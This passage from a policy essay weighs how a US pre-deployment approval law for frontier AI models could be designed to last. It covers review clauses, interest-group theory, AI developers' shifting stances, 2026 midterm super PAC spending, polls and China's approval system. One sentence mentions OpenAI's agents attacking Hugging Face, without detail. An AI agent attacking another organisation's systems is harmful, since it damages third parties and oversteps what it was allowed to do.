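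A compulsory review with no expiry date suits the approval requirement, because developers could prepare for the tests without having to predict a renewal vote. Many American states already review temporary laws and agencies regularly. Mercatus Center (2015) describes terms of four to twelve years, after which legislative staff or auditors usually recommend ending the law or agency, changing it or leaving it alone. An AI law could be reviewed on the same cycle but stay in force unless legislators voted to change or repeal it. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* describes the review as central to whether sunset clauses on emergency laws work.

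Reviews cost money and attract lobbying, which helps explain why twelve states gave them up, according to a survey that Underhill and Ayres cite. Congress can also ignore a review's report, so an approval law could guarantee a quick vote on the reviewers' recommendations. Under the SANDBOX Act's similar procedure for repealing rules, a House committee loses control of a proposal if it doesn't act within 10 legislative days.

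The standard that reviewers apply also matters. Underhill and Ayres discuss conditional sunsets, under which a law lapses unless an evaluation finds that it works. This would be risky for AI approval, because a regulator would struggle to prove that it had prevented a catastrophe. It would be safer to keep the approval requirement unless reviewers found that the tests failed to identify dangerous models, or that another method would identify them at lower cost.

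A stricter default can push developers who dislike it to negotiate a settlement. For example, Congress could start with voluntary review and make approval compulsory after three years unless it passes a different law. Ranchordás similarly describes "sunrise clauses", which set safety limits for a risky technology before it arrives.

This approach can fail if each side expects the other to give way. In 2011 Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts meant to be unpleasant enough to force a budget deal. There was no deal, and the cuts began in 2013. A stricter default for AI should therefore be a rule that the government could tolerate for several years. Congress could still postpone it, as the European Union did with its high-risk rules, but opponents would have to pass a law to do so.

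If supporters of approval can't get the votes for a permanent requirement, they could accept an end date rather than wait for a better bill. Their condition would be that the law keeps covering every model whose training began before that date, and that the regulator keeps its powers and budget until it has decided on all of them. A developer starting training in the law's final years would know which rules applied to its model. It might delay training to escape them, but it would risk falling behind its rivals.

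## Which interests sustain an approval regime and which undo it?

An approval law with no end date still needs defenders, because opponents can try every year to cut its budget, waive its tests or replace it. Some economists and political scientists think defenders matter more than the law's design, because institutions last only while someone powerful wants to keep them.

### Bankers and low inflation

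*Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen 1995) applied this argument to central banks. Posen argued that independent central banks and low inflation both resulted from a financial sector that disliked inflation and had the influence to oppose it, whereas many economists believed that the independence caused the low inflation. Bringing inflation down puts people out of work, so a central bank that does it makes enemies, and its legal independence won't stop them from changing the law. Bankers can protect it because they follow its decisions closely, advise politicians on monetary policy and supply some of the candidates for governor.

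Posen could not measure bankers' influence directly, so he built an index. A country got a point if its banks could combine businesses such as lending and selling securities, which would give the financial sector more of a common interest. It got another if someone other than the central bank supervised the banks, since bankers would not be in conflict with the central bank over supervision. Federal countries also got a point, because bankers can act together across regions. Posen then subtracted the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belonged to different parties, because he expected a national lobby to do better when dealing with a few strong party leaders.

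Posen tested the index on 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989. A country one standard deviation higher on the index typically had a legal independence score 0.10 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, and inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once he took the index into account, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. The pattern was weaker in a sample of 32 countries that included 15 developing ones.

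The index measures how well bankers could make themselves heard, but not what they wanted. Brazil's banks had invested heavily in computers and branches to cope with rapid inflation, and they made large profits from it. Brazil would have scored well above average on the index, but Posen left it out of the statistical analysis because he expected banks in such countries to adapt to inflation instead of fighting it. Federalism and party systems may also affect inflation in ways unrelated to bankers.

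The law probably has some effect too. Acemoglu and colleagues later found that inflation fell after central bank reform in countries with moderate checks on politicians. Posen himself thought a central bank needed both legal independence and a coalition to defend it, though he still said in a 2010 speech, *When central banks buy bonds*, that early research had put too much weight on legal forms.

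His argument fits the Federal Reserve's recent record. In July 2025, while Trump was demanding lower interest rates, the heads of several of the largest American banks publicly defended the Fed's independence. The same banks had led the opposition to the Fed's plan to raise their capital requirements, and the Fed retreated from that plan.

An AI regulator might therefore look for allies among companies it doesn't regulate, such as banks and utilities that fear AI-assisted attacks. Brazil's experience also suggests that if approval is delayed, companies that build their business around unrestricted releases will have more reason to oppose it.

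### Reforms that last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms that served the general public at the expense of organised groups. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates. But the groups that had benefited from them still existed, and Congress could easily grant new breaks. Within a few years it had raised rates and was adding breaks again.

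Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the change lasted. Until then, a federal board had decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Congress abolished the board, airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, and new low-cost carriers entered the market. These carriers had good reason to oppose a return to the old system, and some of the airlines that might have wanted it back went bankrupt.

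A 1990 law on acid rain created supporters by giving power companies permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which they could sell or save. Companies that had bought cleaner equipment or built up a stock of permits wanted the programme to continue. The permits lost nearly all their value around 2010, after court rulings and stricter regulations undermined the market, but the fall in emissions lasted.

Patashnik's cases suggest that a reform survives if it breaks up the coalition against it or leads people to invest in the new arrangement. AI approval would leave the same few developers in place, so its survival would depend mostly on people investing in it. Developers would pay for their first applications immediately, while auditors and insurers would need years to build a business around the results, so the regime would probably be weakest in its first few years.

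### The FDA's reputation

A regulator can also protect itself by earning public trust. In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate. The drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The company contacted her and her superiors about 50 times. It withdrew the application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. That summer the Washington Post told the story and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. Congress strengthened the drug law in October.

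Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that episodes like this gave the FDA more power than its statute did. Companies hesitated to fight an agency whose doubts could ruin a product. Judges deferred to its scientists, and politicians did not want to be blamed for another thalidomide disaster. Companies also benefited, because doctors trusted drugs the FDA had approved.

Protecting a reputation for caution may lead FDA officials to delay drugs too much, because the public is more likely to notice a harmful drug they approved than a useful one they delayed. Reputation also doesn't guarantee firmness. In 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm even though none of its outside advisers had voted in the drug's favour.

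An AI regulator would start without this reputation and would find it hard to earn one in the same way, because it would rarely get the kind of proof that events in Europe gave Kelsey. It could still build a record by finding flaws that developers missed but later confirmed. The American review makes this difficult because its tests are classified, so outsiders can't give officials credit for being right.

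### What the companies have wanted

Developers' positions have changed. Altman called for a licensing agency before a Senate committee in 2023. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed the call within days, and Mark Zuckerberg had earlier endorsed a federal regulator for digital companies, according to Brookings. But in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

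In early June 2026, Sam Altman still opposed pre-deployment approval. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he urged lawmakers to reject approvals and fund testing by the Commerce Department. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts that when officials restricted GPT-5.6 later that month, OpenAI objected to such government access becoming "the long-term default". By September, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, the company was asking for mandatory national rules with "pre-deployment evaluation gates". This was a large shift in three months, though not necessarily a return to licensing, because a gate could mean only that a developer must complete a test.

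| Developer | Position before 2026 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For licensing in 2023, against approval in 2025 | Against approval in June; for mandatory evaluation before release in September |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable to the amended SB 1047 | For a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases |
| Google DeepMind | Google opposed SB 1047 | Hassabis proposed industry-funded tests that would later become compulsory |
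| Microsoft | Smith called for licences in 2023 | Nadella praised Hassabis's plan |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | Zuckerberg lobbied against the May order; Meta signed the September accord |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported SB 1047 | Musk lobbied against the May order; SpaceX signed the September accord |

OpenAI's change may reflect its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The alternative to legislation had also worsened. In early June it was a voluntary review, but by July OpenAI had seen export controls and informal permission. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes a trade group's policy head on the "real need for a formal process" to replace one-off licences. It adds that companies were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed controls on them too. Arbitrary control may therefore have created some demand for a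 proper approval law, but that demand could fade if a later administration left developers alone.

### Election spending in 2026

Companies and their executives also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, so the contest was partly between developers.

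Sataua puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, uses a different tracker and counts $72.3 million. Groups favouring safeguards or opposing the industry spent $44.4 million of that, more than the $27.9 million spent by industry-aligned groups. The recorded figures may not show where all the money went, because Leading the Future reportedly routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026, citing The Intercept).

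The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

| Group | General election results |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
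| Public First | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which campaign against the AI industry's influence | All the candidates they targeted lost |

Party seems to have mattered more than AI in these apparent defeats for the industry. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Public First backed candidates in both parties for the same reason, but the Democrats it backed won while the Republicans mostly lost. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had strongly pro-AI records, but we can't tell whether those records hurt them without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar ones.

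The midterm results weaken one part of Callander's account of growing industry power, which used the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 spending as an example. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that Fairshake, the main crypto campaign-spending network, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates. White argues that much of the industry's influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of this money, so visible defeats reduce that influence.

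Campaign money still seems to do better in races that fewer people follow. In competitive primaries and runoffs, nearly two-thirds of the crypto industry's money backed winners. A lawmaker who supports pre-deployment approval may have more to fear from a primary than from a general election. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and is looking towards 2028, though Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

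### What voters want

Polls show broad support for regulating AI, but the questions differ in what they ask people to give up.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Is the bigger worry that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
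| Future of Life Institute, May 2026 | Republican voters | Should the government test models before release, and have the power to block those that threaten national security? | 79% for testing, 87% for the power to block |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote? | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

The Gallup question is the most useful because it mentions a downside. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and few people would oppose blocking something a pollster describes as a threat to national security. Kahn, who reported the national security poll, did not give its exact wording or sample size. None of the pollsters asked whether people would accept waiting months for a better model, or seeing a Chinese company release one first.

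Support this broad may still lose to organised opposition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approval costs each of five developers $1 billion a year and is worth $40 a year to each of 250 million adults. The public gains $10 billion, twice what the developers lose. But each developer would have reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to end the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to protect a $40 benefit. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in 1965, and Posen used Olson's work to explain why bankers lobby so effectively.

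The imbalance shrinks when an issue decides votes. The exit poll suggests that AI may have begun to decide them, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that more voters named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. The poll question also combined AI with data centres. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in May seven in ten Americans told Gallup they would oppose one in their community. People who dislike a data centre's effect on their electricity bill may not care whether officials test the models it runs.

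Approval has supporters on the right as well. In May more than 60 Trump allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In Newsweek's ratings of every member of Congress, the parties' average positions on AI safety and regulation were close. This could help a law survive a change in the party in power.

### Who gains once approval exists

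Organised supporters could appear after the law passes, as they did for the acid rain programme. A developer that has built a testing team and a secure data centre doesn't want a rival to enter the market without doing the same. This gives it a reason to defend the law only if such rivals exist. If every developer already complies, they could all save money by working together to end the law.

Auditors would be more dependable allies, because the approval requirement would create demand for their work. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress made large companies pay outside auditors to check their financial controls. Companies complained about the cost, and Congress permanently exempted smaller ones in 2010, but larger ones must still comply.

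Insurers need a standard before they can price a risk. In 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related losses from some policies. An insurer that covered only approved models would give customers a reason to want approval, and could keep requiring the tests if officials became lax. Hospitals and banks that buy AI might also value approval, because their managers could cite it if something went wrong. These buyers would support the regime only if approval predicted how safely a model performed.

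The groups that gain from an approval regime can also capture it. Developers that have paid for compliance may want tests that are expensive for newcomers. Auditors profit from more audits whether or not the audits find anything. Buyers may want approval to protect them from lawsuits even when they use a model carelessly.

An approval regime can last because it protects the companies it licenses from competition. The US Civil Aeronautics Board did not admit a single new major airline from its creation in 1938 until deregulation, although dozens of companies applied. The regime lasted forty years with the support of the airlines it licensed, while passengers paid higher fares. An AI approval law could reduce the risk of such protection by giving small developers a say in the design of the tests and letting outside researchers check whether approved models are safer. The government could also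 choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

### Does approval hand the lead to China?

Opponents of approval most often argue that it would help China. Trump gave this reason for cancelling the May signing, and Stratfor warned in June that limits on releases could give Chinese developers a victory. The argument is worth answering because the American lead is short. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models within weeks of their release, which suggests a gap of months.

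How much a review reduces the American lead over China depends on how long it takes. Suppose American developers release models five months ahead of Chinese ones and a review takes one month. The lead falls to four months and stays there, because developers can train their next model during the review. But the developer loses a month of sales before competitors catch up, so it has less money for the next model. A long refusal to approve one type of model could eliminate the lead in that type. The lead that matters most for national security, though, is in the models that the armed forces and intelligence agencies can use, and an approval law could let them use a model while officials review it for public release.

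China also has an approval system. Since August 15, 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials call the process "filing," but a service can't legally launch without it. Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until August 31, when the first approvals came through. Regulators had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

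For the assessment, a technical standard from February 2024 requires the developer to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Officials test the service themselves before accepting it.

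The regulator actively enforces these rules. A campaign that began in April 2025 targeted unregistered services, among others, and dealt with more than 3,500 AI apps and other products in its first phase. But the rules focus on what a model tells the public, especially about politics, and much less on whether it could break into a computer network. They exempt research and services that are not open to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can therefore train a more capable model, or serve customers abroad, without this approval.

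China's experience shows that a country can require approval for public chatbots and still make rapid progress in AI. It is weaker evidence about a rule that would hold back a model because of its capabilities, since China has not applied such a rule on the same scale.

### Joint commitments

An agreement with China could reduce the government's temptation to approve unsafe models. In the earlier numerical example, the government approved an unprepared model because releasing it was worth 12 and the expected harm was 10. Suppose 4 of those 12 units came from not falling behind China. If both countries refused unprepared models, release would be worth only 8, and the government would prefer to refuse an unprepared model even without a binding law. It would still approve a prepared model, which has an expected harm of 1.

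The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. In 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu joined American companies in making voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, and later that year the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these agreements required either government to keep a model off the market.

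A narrow agreement between the United States and China would probably be easier to reach than a general one. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so the two might agree on a test for whether a model can help with such weapons, and each refuse to approve models that fail it. Americans could test Chinese open-weight models themselves after release. China would find it harder to check closed American models, so it might ask for access that American companies would be reluctant to give.

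Each government would also need a way out if the other cheated, and developers would have an incentive to claim that it had. The American law could require a published finding of a Chinese violation, open to court review, before officials relaxed the test in response. Otherwise, a rumour about a rival's model might be enough to end the commitment.
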